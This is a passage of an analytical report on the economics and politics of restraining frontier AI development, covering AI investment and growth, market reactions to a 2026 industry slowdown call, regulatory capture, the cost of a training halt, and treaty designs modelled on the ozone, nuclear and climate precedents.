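The US national accounts have no separate category for AI, so any figure for its share of growth is an estimate. Vanguard's figures suggest a rough range of 0.4% to 1.2% of gross domestic product (GDP) for AI's contribution in 2026. The upper figure compares the year's $361 billion rise in hyperscalers' capital expenditure with an economy of roughly $31 trillion. The lower figure excludes imported equipment, which doesn't add to GDP. It assumes that 65% of the extra money buys servers and networking equipment, as at Alphabet, and that all of that equipment is imported.

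In an economy growing by 2% a year, the estimate would range from a fifth to almost three fifths of growth. The true figure could be below this range, because some of the spending takes place in other countries and some of the increase reflects higher prices, or above it, because the calculation leaves out power plants, smaller data-centre builders and the extra spending of people whose AI shares have gained value.

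AI investment adds to economic growth only when it rises from one year to the next. If hyperscalers spent $1.1 trillion in 2027 and the same again in 2028, the second year's spending would support about as many builders and electricians as the first but would contribute nothing to growth. A government that relies on AI investment for growth therefore needs spending to keep rising, and even a rule that held spending steady would reduce growth.

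There is little direct evidence that economic dependence on AI investment has changed policy. When Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails, he gave American leadership as the reason. A president who cared only about the race with China might have said the same even if investment were half as large.

### Share prices after the September call

Amodei called for a slowdown on Saturday, 12 September 2026, and Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Many AI shares fell when markets opened on Monday. *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (凤凰网, 2026), which relays CNBC's reporting, describes the moves in Asia and Europe, and *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the moves in New York that morning.

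| Company or index | Move on 14 September | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, a large OpenAI investor | down 10% | 凤凰网 |
| SK Hynix | down over 6% | 凤凰网 |
| ASML | down over 4% | 凤凰网 |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | down almost 6% | Roytburg |
| Nvidia | down over 3% | Roytburg |
| Amazon | down about 1.6% | Roytburg |
| Meta | up about 1.4% | Roytburg |
| Microsoft | up 1.6% | Roytburg |
| Alphabet | up almost 2% | Roytburg |

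The falls may partly reflect other bad news that day, so they are not a reliable measure of what investors thought a slowdown would cost. Oil had climbed above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5%, and markets expected another rise in interest rates.

Economists usually try to remove such influences by comparing a share with the whole market. If *R* is the share's return, *R*ₘ is the market's and β is how strongly the share normally moves with the market, the part left to explain is

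$$R-\beta R_m$$

The Nasdaq index fell 1% that Monday, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). If chip shares normally move 1.5 times as much as the market, the market's fall accounts for 1.5 points of their 6% fall, which leaves 4.5 points. This estimate is rough because the 6% fall was measured in the morning and the Nasdaq includes many of the same companies.

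Even a perfect estimate of that remainder would not give the cost of a slowdown, because the remainder also depends on how much more likely investors came to think a slowdown was. A fall of 4.5% could mean that they thought a slowdown had become 10 percentage points more likely and would cut chipmakers' value by 45%, or that it had become 50 points more likely and would cut their value by 9%. Gil Luria, an analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, doubted that the companies were slowing down at all, since none had announced a halt to training.

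The split between chipmakers and their customers is more informative, because bad news about oil or interest rates would not obviously raise Alphabet's shares. Luria explains the split by saying that hyperscalers could stop adding data centres and collect the returns from those they already have. Amazon's cash flow rose in the same way when it built fewer warehouses after the pandemic. If he is right, the biggest investors in AI have less reason to fight a limit than you would expect from their spending, as long as the limit binds their rivals too.

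Chipmakers and equipment suppliers have more reason to resist international oversight, and many of them are outside the United States. Inspectors would need the cooperation of the South Korean and Dutch governments to count memory chips and lithography machines, and those governments would be acting against some of their countries' most valuable companies.

### Competition for investment

Governments also compete for AI investment. Suppose two countries compete for data centres worth 10 in total, and a strict safety rule would be worth 3 to each country that adopts it. If both or neither adopt the rule, each gets half the data centres. If only one adopts it, the other gets them all.

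| | Other country has no rule | Other country has the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5 | 10 |
| Rule | 3 | 8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each country ends up with a payoff of 5 when it could have had 8. Competition for investment thus weakens national rules but gives both governments a reason to want common rules.

Competition for data centres works most strongly against the kind of limit that treaty supporters want, a cap on training, because such a cap applies where the chips are. It has less effect on rules like the European Union's AI Act, which applies to models that companies offer in Europe, wherever they train them. A company can't escape the Act by building data centres in Texas.

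Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give a fuller account of such competition in *AI regulation* (2025). They begin with one country, whose government decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade, and the government either steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion. Finally, a company may leave the market. The four possible results are no rules, compliance, partial evasion or withdrawal.

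Suppose a company earns 100 in a country, complying with a rule would cost it 30, and the fine for breaking the rule is 50. Breaking the rule costs less on average than complying if the chance of a fine is below 60%. The company would leave only if its cheapest way of staying cost more than 100. If it is also planning a data centre that the government badly wants, officials may hesitate to fine it. The chance of a fine could then fall below 60%, and the company would ignore the rule even though it was still law.

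Lancieri and colleagues also consider other countries, whose governments use rules on AI, privacy and intellectual property to promote their own interests. A government with a large market can set strict rules early and hope companies will adopt them everywhere, as Apple did when the EU required USB-C chargers. Another government can loosen its rules to draw companies away from stricter countries, which is how Lancieri and colleagues interpret Trump's January 2025 order cancelling several of Biden's AI safety measures. China keeps tight control over training data and foreign AI systems, which also protects its own developers.

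Companies play governments off against each other. They can threaten to hold back a product, as Meta and Apple have done in Europe, or press a government to protect them from foreign rivals. Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them for their own benefit. Lancieri and colleagues think technology companies have captured Ireland's privacy regulator, and that the French developer Mistral has partly captured AI policy in the EU.

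They considered four global outcomes: separate national rules that coexist, harmonised rules, one power's rules spreading everywhere, and a full split into national systems. They expected something close to the last, with governments insisting on their own rules for what matters most to them, such as computing infrastructure, and cooperating in groups of like-minded countries. The American and Chinese groupings of 2026 fit that forecast well. But the model sorts cases and can't measure how far investment influenced any decision.

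### The European Union and Britain

European governments began softening the AI Act before most of the investment in AI arrived. In late 2023, France and Germany successfully pressed for weaker requirements on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, citing competitiveness. Hyperscalers were then spending less than a third of what they spend in 2026. Hopes for domestic developers such as Mistral explain the softening better than the American investment boom does.

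Investment played a larger part in the later shift. In a study for Chatham House, Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the EU's move from safety towards competitiveness to pressure from industry, fear of an American backlash, and anxiety about stifling growth that Europe badly needs. They also report that the digital industry's lobbying spending in Brussels rose by over 50% in four years, to $175 million in 2025. That spending covered everything from advertising to app stores, so only part of it concerned AI.

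In February 2025 the European Commission dropped a proposed AI liability law, and that November it proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. It said the delay was needed because the technical standards that companies would use to comply weren't ready. That reason was genuine, but a government less worried about growth might have pushed ahead anyway.

Europe has not retreated on regulation everywhere. Constantin (2026) explains in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that, from 9 December 2026, EU law treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person need not prove that its maker was careless. The AI Act is also still law. Investment and growth seem to have made European governments more cautious about adding burdens, but not to have made them give up on regulation.

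Britain is a clearer case of investment replacing regulation. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Wilkinson and colleagues note that the government courted American investment instead. It signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

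But the United States, where the investment comes from, is also Britain's main ally, and its government dislikes AI regulation. Ministers who wanted good relations with Trump on trade and defence would have had reason to delay a bill even if no American company had planned to build anything in Britain. They may also have doubted that a British law could do much about models trained abroad. It is unclear from the evidence how much each of these motives mattered.

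Either way, Britain and the EU would probably find it easier to join a common rule than to adopt their own first. If the United States accepted the same limit, they would not lose investment to it or risk angering it. Their retreat is therefore stronger evidence against the feasibility of national rules than against that of an international agreement, although it also means fewer governments are pressing Washington to negotiate.

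### Governments as buyers, funders and owners

Some governments have their own money at stake. The United States acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and Intel's shares fell 5% to 6% on the morning after the slowdown call. In December 2025 Trump said the government would take a quarter of the proceeds from sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Gulf state funds own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, and China's state-dominated banks help finance AI there.

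None of these interests is large enough to decide policy by itself. If the government's Intel shares became worthless, the federal budget would barely change. The military's interest as a customer probably matters more, because officials who see AI as a weapon have a non-financial reason to keep it improving.

A government also gains power over a company by being its customer or owner. As a customer, it can make safety tests a condition of a contract, and as an owner, it can vote its shares or insist on seeing the accounts. The US government had contracts with leading AI companies and still put a hold on the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

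It is hard to say how far these interests reach, because so much of the financing is private. In a September discussion that appears in *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (Hendrix, 2026), Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations complained that Americans don't know who is funding AI, and that many of the innovators don't know either. Investment can also weaken a rule without anyone repealing it. Duffy described a data centre in Memphis that had harmed people living nearby. Rules to protect them already existed, Duffy said, but officials had cut the permitting process short in their rush to support the technology.

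### When companies ask for rules

The heads of the richest AI companies are asking for regulation, so money does not simply block it. Amodei, Altman and Musk all backed a slowdown in September, and Amodei has since proposed binding legislation.

One explanation is that they mean it. Amodei had warned about AI's risks for years before Anthropic had much to sell. In the September essay, he acknowledges accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, and replies that Anthropic has tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit". Anthropic has also acted on some of its proposals without waiting for a law. It has committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists other voluntary steps, which according to Parekh include a 14-day version of a proposed speed limit on AI that improves itself. A self-imposed limit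 does not harm competitors, though 14 days is a short delay.

The other explanation is regulatory capture. Rules often cost about the same for a large company as for a small one. A $10 million annual safety audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earned $10 billion a year, but 10% for one that earned $100 million. The larger company might welcome the audit even if it did nothing for safety.

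In September, David Sacks, who now chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies that if they feared superintelligence they could "agree not to build it". Constantin reports that Sacks accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and of seeking an approval process that would replace product liability. He also questioned the independence of METR, the group Amodei had suggested as an evaluator. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said fears about AI were "becoming a panic".

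Sacks's advice to the companies is harder to follow than he suggests. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may well break antitrust law, which is why the companies want an exemption. One company could lawfully slow down alone, but it would fall behind the others. Sacks has a point about the exemption's scope, since an exemption for a safety agreement might also protect talks about prices or market shares.

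Karpf, who is on the opposite side politically, has a similar suspicion. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". He thinks Amodei wants the government to require the tests and audits that Anthropic already does, which would give Anthropic an advantage, and that Amodei would revise his proposals if they got in the company's way. He compares evaluators without government backing to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed. Noah (2026) likewise argues in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design it.

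Both Sacks and Karpf would rely more on holding companies liable for the harm they cause. Liability works well for ordinary accidents with identifiable victims. It is a poor safeguard against a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, because the company could not pay, and its managers would know this in advance.

Karpf's main evidence is that Anthropic did not delay its share offering. The company filed for it on 26 October, six weeks after Amodei's call (Anthropic, 2026). It listed on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed 17% above the offer price on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Investors evidently did not expect Amodei's proposals to ruin the company. They may have thought that rules would help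 it or that Congress wouldn't pass them.

The offering gives Anthropic's leaders a direct financial interest in its growth and brings in new shareholders who will expect it. But those shareholders can't outvote the founders. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that seven founders keep 50.1% of the votes, so they could slow down despite investors' objections or speed up despite everyone else's. A person who sincerely feared AI might also sell shares to stay ahead of less careful companies, so the offering is consistent with both sincere concern and financial self-interest.

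Anthropic's request for a lower compute threshold is equally ambiguous. A lower threshold would extend the rules to smaller competitors, which a company trying to shape the rules in its own favor would want, but it would probably also cover some of Anthropic's own models that fall below the current threshold.

OpenAI's position is harder to identify because its chief executive supported a slowdown while its president, Greg Brockman, was a leading donor to a network campaigning for light regulation. Both could be sincere, and Brockman gave as an individual. A government shouldn't treat one executive's essay or interview as the position of a company, let alone of an industry.

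A company's motives matter less than the content of its proposal, because a self-interested company can still propose a good rule. Better tests are whether the rule would bind the company that proposed it, whether someone the company doesn't pay would enforce it, and whether a smaller developer could afford to comply. Amodei's call for outside evaluators passes the first test, and would pass the second only if governments appointed or funded the evaluators.

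### If investment fell

A fall in investment might remove much of the resistance to regulation, depending on how fast investment fell and why. Companies might have less to spend on politics, countries might have fewer data centres to compete for, and a limit on training might threaten less growth.

A gradual levelling-off in AI investment would probably help regulation. Hyperscalers would still be profitable, and their cash flow would improve if Luria is right. Economic growth would slow as AI contributed less to it, but banks would not fail and governments would not face an emergency. Companies that had already stopped expanding would also give up less by accepting a common limit.

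A crash in AI investment could delay regulation. If hyperscalers' spending fell in one year from $777 billion to its 2025 level of $416 billion, the drop would subtract roughly 0.4% to 1.2% from American output, before counting losses to shareholders and lenders. Governments facing a recession tend to protect employers and postpone new burdens on them. Weak growth has already had a similar effect in the EU, where it was one reason for the turn towards competitiveness.

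After the 2008 financial crisis, governments rescued the banks and agreed on stricter international capital rules about two years later. The rescue did not prevent regulation, and public anger about the bailouts probably helped bring it about. An AI crash could also lead to regulation, but the banks were plainly responsible for the financial crisis. If AI companies merely lost their investors' money, voters would have less reason to demand safety rules, and governments might think the danger had passed.

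A government that rescued AI companies would have unusual power over them. It could require them to register their chips or admit inspectors in return for loans, and an international agreement could later build on those conditions. Officials would have to prepare the terms beforehand, because there would be little time to draft them during a panic.

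## What restraint would cost, and who could be paid to accept it

A limit on frontier AI would hurt many people who don't build models. Chipmakers would probably lose the most for their size, because their sales depend on growth in computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the world added the equivalent of about 13 million H100 chips in 2025 and ended the year with 20 million. If chips last five years, keeping that stock constant would take four million new ones a year. A limit that stopped expansion would therefore cut sales by about 70% from their 2025 level, even if every existing data centre stayed busy. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which host much of the supply chain, would lose jobs and tax revenue.

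Data-centre owners are safer as long as their tenants keep paying. *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) finds that long-term debt and off-balance-sheet deals pay for a rising share of AI construction. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks and employs Eren, describes a common arrangement in which a new company borrows to build a data centre, while a hyperscaler takes a minority stake and commits to renting the site or buying its capacity for years. The lenders have little reason to care what the chips compute until the tenant leaves. They then own a specialised building when other possible tenants face the same limit.

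These lenders include ordinary banks and savers. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers, private lenders and utilities involved in AI finance, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Much of that is lending to companies that would easily survive a limit. Bond investors have also lent heavily, and the Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026 (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). Pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds finance more of this boom than of earlier ones (Slok, 2026). These investors can't withdraw their money overnight, so a limit might cause slow losses more than a sudden panic. But the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls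 AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", so it is hard to predict who would bear the losses.

Power suppliers could sell their electricity to someone else if the grid can carry it there, but the owner of a gas turbine beside a remote data centre may have no other customer.

Anthropic has published more detail than any other model company. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts its commitments to buy cloud computing at $475 billion or more, and at up to $750 billion with chip leases. Anthropic must pay much of that however little its customers use, and many of those customers can leave at short notice. The $475 billion alone is nearly 15 times its annualized revenue in early 2026. Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet these commitments, so even a limit that slowed its growth could make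 them harder to meet.

Some of Anthropic's contracts are easier to leave. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Epoch AI describes another deal, in which a company borrows to buy chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, with the chips as collateral for the loan. This deal is riskier for the lenders because a strict limit could leave Anthropic less able to pay and lower the value of the chips at the same time.

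### Stranded assets and machines that keep working

A stranded asset is an investment that loses its value early because rules or markets change. Suppose a developer pays $1 billion for a cluster that should last five years, and after two years a treaty bans the training it was built for. The cluster is still worth $600 million on the company's books. If its best permitted use is worth $450 million, the treaty strands $150 million.

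Most AI chips can serve customers as well as train models, so a limit on training need not leave them idle. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a filing, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says demand has historically exceeded capacity. In the same filing, the company warns that if its needs change, it may be left with infrastructure that suits them poorly.

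Serving customers may also bring in less money than it first appears. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on compute for customers and $9.7 billion on compute for research and development. Moving all of it to customers would multiply their supply by five. If other developers did the same, prices would have to fall to attract enough use. With supply multiplied by *m*, and a 1% price cut raising use by *ε*%, revenue would change by a factor of

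$$m^{1-1/\varepsilon}$$

Gan cites estimates that put *ε* just above 1 in the short run. If it is 1.1, a fivefold increase in supply raises revenue by only about 16%. If customers find more uses over time and *ε* rises to 2, the same increase more than doubles revenue. In either case the chips stay useful and customers gain from cheaper AI, but the chips' owners might still ask for compensation.

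Gan also estimates what customers lose when a developer does more safety research. The estimate starts from the scenario assumed in Gan's other models, in which half the compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. One option raises the safety share to 14.8% by taking compute only from customers, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7% without delaying new models. Another leaves customers' share unchanged, cuts capability research to 40.7% and raises safety to 14.3%. If the chips taken from capability research could never serve customers, customers lose no more than under the first option, the chance of catastrophe falls to 54.8%, and new models arrive at most five weeks late.

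In Gan's model, a developer loses less by taking compute for safety from capability research than from other uses whenever capability research takes up more than about 64% of its total compute. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in early 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, though that share includes free users and some safety work.

### The price of a 90-day halt

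The cost of a short halt can be roughly estimated from the $777 billion that Vanguard gives for hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2026. The halt would last about as long as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei has proposed waiting before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The estimate assumes that everything the hyperscalers bought loses its value evenly over five years, that half the compute is used for research the halt would forbid, and that this half sits idle.

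$$\frac{777}{5}\times\frac{90}{365}\times\frac{1}{2}\approx 19$$

The purchases lose about $155 billion of value a year, or $38 billion in 90 days, so the idle half costs about $19 billion. Hyperscalers spend that much in nine days. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Cost of a 90-day halt |
|---|---|
| None | $19 billion |
| 35% of the spending is not for AI | $12 billion |
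| Servers last six years and buildings 20 | $12 billion |
| Research uses 20% of the compute | $8 billion |
| Investors also need a 6% annual return | $25 billion |
| Spending from 2022 to 2025 counts too | $43 billion |

The research share is the weakest assumption. A 50% share is reasonable for a company like OpenAI, which Gan reports spent about half its compute budget on research and development in 2025. But OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of that year, and hyperscalers rent much of the rest to ordinary businesses. Even counting the research that Google, Meta and xAI do on their own chips, a global share of 20% looks more likely than 50%. Companies would also reassign some machines, which would lower the cost further.

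Lost revenue could push the cost well above any figure in the table. If a developer's revenue doubles every year and a halt delays that growth by 90 days, its revenue will be about 16% lower than it would have been for as long as it stays 90 days behind. The developer would also still have to pay rent and interest.

Anthropic's own accounts provide a figure that doesn't depend on guesses about depreciation. At its spending rate in early 2026, 90 days of research compute cost about $4.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that the company had $131 billion on hand, so it could afford a halt of that length. But Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

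Multiplying these figures by 12 would not give the cost of a three-year pause, because companies would stop buying chips for research. That would reduce the waste at data centres but shift the loss to chipmakers. A longer pause would also forgo more of the benefits that better AI might bring to medicine and science, which is one reason why, as Finke notes, most proposals for a limit include plans for ending it.

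### Why countries stay out of treaties

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies agreements that countries would keep out of self-interest, since nobody can force them to keep a treaty. Such agreements are difficult to form, as the earlier example of five countries shows. Each country has an AI programme that gives its owner a benefit of 10 and causes a harm of 4 to every country, including its owner. If two countries refrain together, they lose 10 and avoid only 8 in harm for each programme they cancel. Three countries would avoid 12, so three is the smallest group that gains by refraining.

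| Countries that refrain | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| None | | −10 |
| Three | −8 | 2 |
| Four | −4 | 6 |
| All five | 0 | |

If one of the three members leaves, the other two resume their programmes and everyone's payoff is −10, so all three stay. But an outsider that joins them sees its payoff fall from 2 to −4. The agreement therefore stays at three members, and two programmes keep running.

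A trade penalty slightly above 6 would bring both outsiders in. The three original members could also pay each outsider slightly more than 6 to join. The two payments would cost them little more than 12, while full membership would be worth an extra 8 to each of them, or 24 in total. However, a member might then threaten to leave so that the others would pay it too.

In this example, two remaining programmes do less harm than five. The danger from superintelligence may not shrink as the number of programmes falls because, as Scher and colleagues argue, anyone who built it anywhere would threaten everyone.

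### Ozone, nuclear power and climate

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the chemicals, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), that were destroying the ozone layer. Industry's financial interests ended up helping the treaty. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, notes that the companies making CFCs were also the best placed to make substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market in place of the old one.

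Article 4 of the treaty bans trade in the chemicals with countries that stay outside. The parties never had to impose this ban, because the threat was enough. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that each new member shrank the market left to outsiders, until staying out made little sense. Article 5 gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a Multilateral Fund paid their costs of doing so. India, which had planned to make more CFCs, resisted at first but joined in 1992.

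Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared CFC emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the Montreal Protocol had made a real difference. Some economists argued that treaties like it only formalize what countries would have done anyway.

A company that wants a more capable AI model can't get the same advantage from an older one, whereas a refrigerator cools just as well with another gas. The payments would also have to be far larger. Rich countries had put $2.27 billion into the Multilateral Fund by July 2007, and Anthropic spent more than four times that on research compute in six months. The closest parallel is in hardware, where chipmakers could profit from replacing old chips with ones that help inspectors check what is being computed.

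The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, offers countries without nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology in return for inspection. Article III requires them to accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting to check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It also forbids members to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to these countries without safeguards. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises cooperation on it. Reactor makers wanted foreign customers, and safeguards made their governments more willing to let them sell.

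A similar bargain could appeal to countries that want AI but can't build it. It offers less to the United States and China, which already have the technology and would have to accept the strictest limits. The nuclear treaty never solved that problem, since it lets five powers keep their weapons. Limits on AI would also be harder to verify, because inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment but can't yet confirm what a chip is computing. And countries given access to the technology could misuse it. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

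Climate agreements had to deal with far more invested money. Barrett points out that a new coal plant lasts 40 or 50 years, so its owners have decades of income to protect. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emissions limits for industrialised countries, but the United States never ratified it. Canada ratified it and promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level. By 2005 its emissions were about 30% above that target. Under Kyoto's penalty, a country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country had to agree to its own next limit, so it could ask for a looser one that cancelled the penalty. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets countries choose their own targets, and under Article 15 the committee that oversees compliance is "non-punitive".

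The AI industry resembles the fossil-fuel industry in how much its owners could lose, but its assets age much faster. A limit announced five years ahead would make few of today's chips worthless, because most would be due for replacement by then, but developers could spend those five years racing. Far fewer governments and companies would have to agree to a limit on AI than to one on fossil fuels. However, a limit on AI could fail completely if one large developer ignored it, whereas a partial climate agreement still reduces warming a little.

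### Compensation and access

Governments that compensate investors should probably pay for stranded equipment but not for expected profits, because many of those profits will never be earned. Fortune (2026) reports a BIS warning that the hyperscalers are all making the same huge bet because they think only a few companies will dominate, which leaves all of them exposed to disappointment. If governments paid every company what it hoped to earn, they would compensate several companies for profits that only one or two could have earned.

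Investors also knew they were taking a political risk. The cloud-computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on these companies should have expected government intervention. That is a fair argument against fully compensating shareholders, but a less convincing one against compensating a pension fund that bought an ordinary utility's bonds.

A promise of payment could encourage companies to build more, because the public would share their losses. Governments could prevent this by refusing to compensate companies for anything ordered after negotiations began. They could also rent idle chips for safety research, so that the public got something for its money. In the main example, renting half of the hyperscalers' 2026 purchases for 90 days at the rate those purchases lose value would cost the same $19 billion.

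Chip-producing states need a separate offer, because renting existing machines does not compensate companies that sell new ones. A guaranteed order for chips with built-in verification would replace some of the lost sales.

Sharing the benefits of AI can also reduce what states lose by holding back. In the earlier model of two racing states, dividing the prize 70 to 30 instead of giving the winner everything made each state willing to hold back even when the danger was much smaller. But a state that got far ahead might break its promise to share. Finke describes proposals in which signatories jointly hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt another's development by withholding its key. That would make a promise to share more believable, but it would also give a rival power over the computers that a country's economy relied on.

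### Taxes and the Pigouvian matchmaker

A Pigouvian tax charges people for the harm they cause to others. In the five-country example, each programme causes a total harm of 16 to the other four countries. A tax of 16 would turn the owner's gain of 6 into a loss of 10, so the owner would cancel the programme.

Nobody can collect such a tax from a state. A government could tax its own companies' chips or training runs, but if it wanted to win the race, it could return the money through subsidies or defence contracts. Gan also cites research finding that taxes work less well when developers disagree about the danger.

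*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes an independent "matchmaker" in place of a tax collector. The matchmaker would help AI companies find partners for sharing compute, data and some research results, charge for each deal, and spend the money on alignment research. Companies would take part because they gained from it.

For example, suppose two companies would together gain 20 from a deal, but finding a suitable arrangement and checking on each other would cost them 25, so they don't cooperate without help. If a matchmaker removes those costs and charges 6, each company gains 7. The fee should equal the expected harm from the faster progress that the deal brings. If that harm is above 20, the companies refuse the deal, and it does not speed up progress.

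The proposal aims to close what an earlier model calls the "Suicide Region", a range in which competition drives a company to release a dangerous AI even though it expects to lose by doing so. Let *V* be the value of the AI, *I* the cost of releasing it, *S* the share of the value that goes to the follower, *D* the loss from a disaster and π the chance that the release is safe. Fear of being second makes a company release its AI once

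$$V>\frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}$$

but on average the release pays only if

$$V>\frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{(1-S)\pi}$$

With *I* = 10, *S* = 0.2, *D* = 100 and π = 0.8, these thresholds are about 21 and 47. A company whose AI is worth 30 would release it despite expecting a loss. If alignment research raises π to 0.97, the dangerous range disappears.

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Kapelko shows that if too much of the research the fund pays for does this, the matchmaker makes the race worse, and arranging more deals can't fix it. Kapelko would therefore fund only projects that score below a set limit on a measure of how closely safety work tracks general capability, but admits that researchers have no agreed way to separate safety from capability for some kinds of work.

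Kapelko also concedes that national AI programmes in the United States and China could bypass a voluntary matchmaker, but replies that they would lose nothing by staying out, because export controls and political hostility already stop them from cooperating. That explains why they would not join, but they would still be free to race. The mechanism is more realistic among American companies, but Kapelko expects that government funding or protection from lawsuits could lead even them to ignore it. The fee also applies only to deals, so a company that speeds up by spending another $100 billion on its own chips would not pay it.

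### Trade measures against outsiders

Trade penalties don't require the target's consent. In Barrett's example, the World Trade Organization ruled against steel tariffs that the United States had imposed in 2002. The European Union prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, an important state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin.

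This worked because the threat was credible. Barrett warns that harsher penalties are usually less credible because they also hurt the countries that impose them, and that they can start a trade war if the target thinks the treaty is unfair. Members who fear the penalties may also weaken the treaty's limits until they are easy to meet.

Members of an AI treaty could refuse to sell outsiders advanced chips, memory and the machines that make them. They would have good reason to follow through, because cutting off sales would stop forbidden development from moving abroad. The threat would work best on countries that import all their chips and want to host data centres. TSMC and ASML would lose sales, so their governments might want compensation first.

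The threat is much weaker against China, because the United States already withholds many of its best chips. Washington could get more by offering to sell some of them in return for inspections, provided the chips had built-in verification. Penalising the United States would be harder still. Taiwan and South Korea make the chips that American companies need, but they rely on American military protection and would be very unlikely to cut off the supply.

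## Proposals for multilateral oversight and how each treats investment

The main proposals for overseeing AI differ most in how they deal with the United States and China, which spend the most on AI and would be hard for other countries to penalise. Some start with a bargain between those two governments, while others start with what one country, its allies or a few companies can do alone, and leave China for later. The choice also affects what happens to the data centres companies have already built and to the trillions of dollars they have promised to spend.

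### A ban led by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and research that would bring superintelligence closer. The bans would last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that runs the agreement. Other states with power over AI development could join the council later, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that few governments have to approve each change. Inspectors would work at the chip sites, and the two governments could also check on each other independently.

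A deal between the two countries would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Members of the agreement would therefore offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and could impose sanctions on those that refused to join. Scher and colleagues think a sufficiently worried coalition could suppress any dangerous projects outside it.

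The treaty lets people keep using today's AI, so existing data centres could stay open under inspection. But training would need very little of their capacity. The largest permitted run would take about 310,000 hours on one B200 chip running at 40% of its full speed, and would cost roughly $1 million at a rent of $3 an hour. Companies would have to justify building more data centres by the demand for models that were no longer improving much. That demand might be large, but a company like Anthropic, which needs fast revenue growth to meet its commitments, would struggle without better models to sell.

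Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, give up the American lead, forgo some benefits of better AI and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. But they argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that governments already impose strict rules on the nuclear industry to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

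That reply is persuasive if you accept the 10% estimate, which is based on expert opinion, not a record of accidents. It also assumes that the treaty would work. That depends on enforcing the ban on research, which would be the hardest part for inspectors to check.

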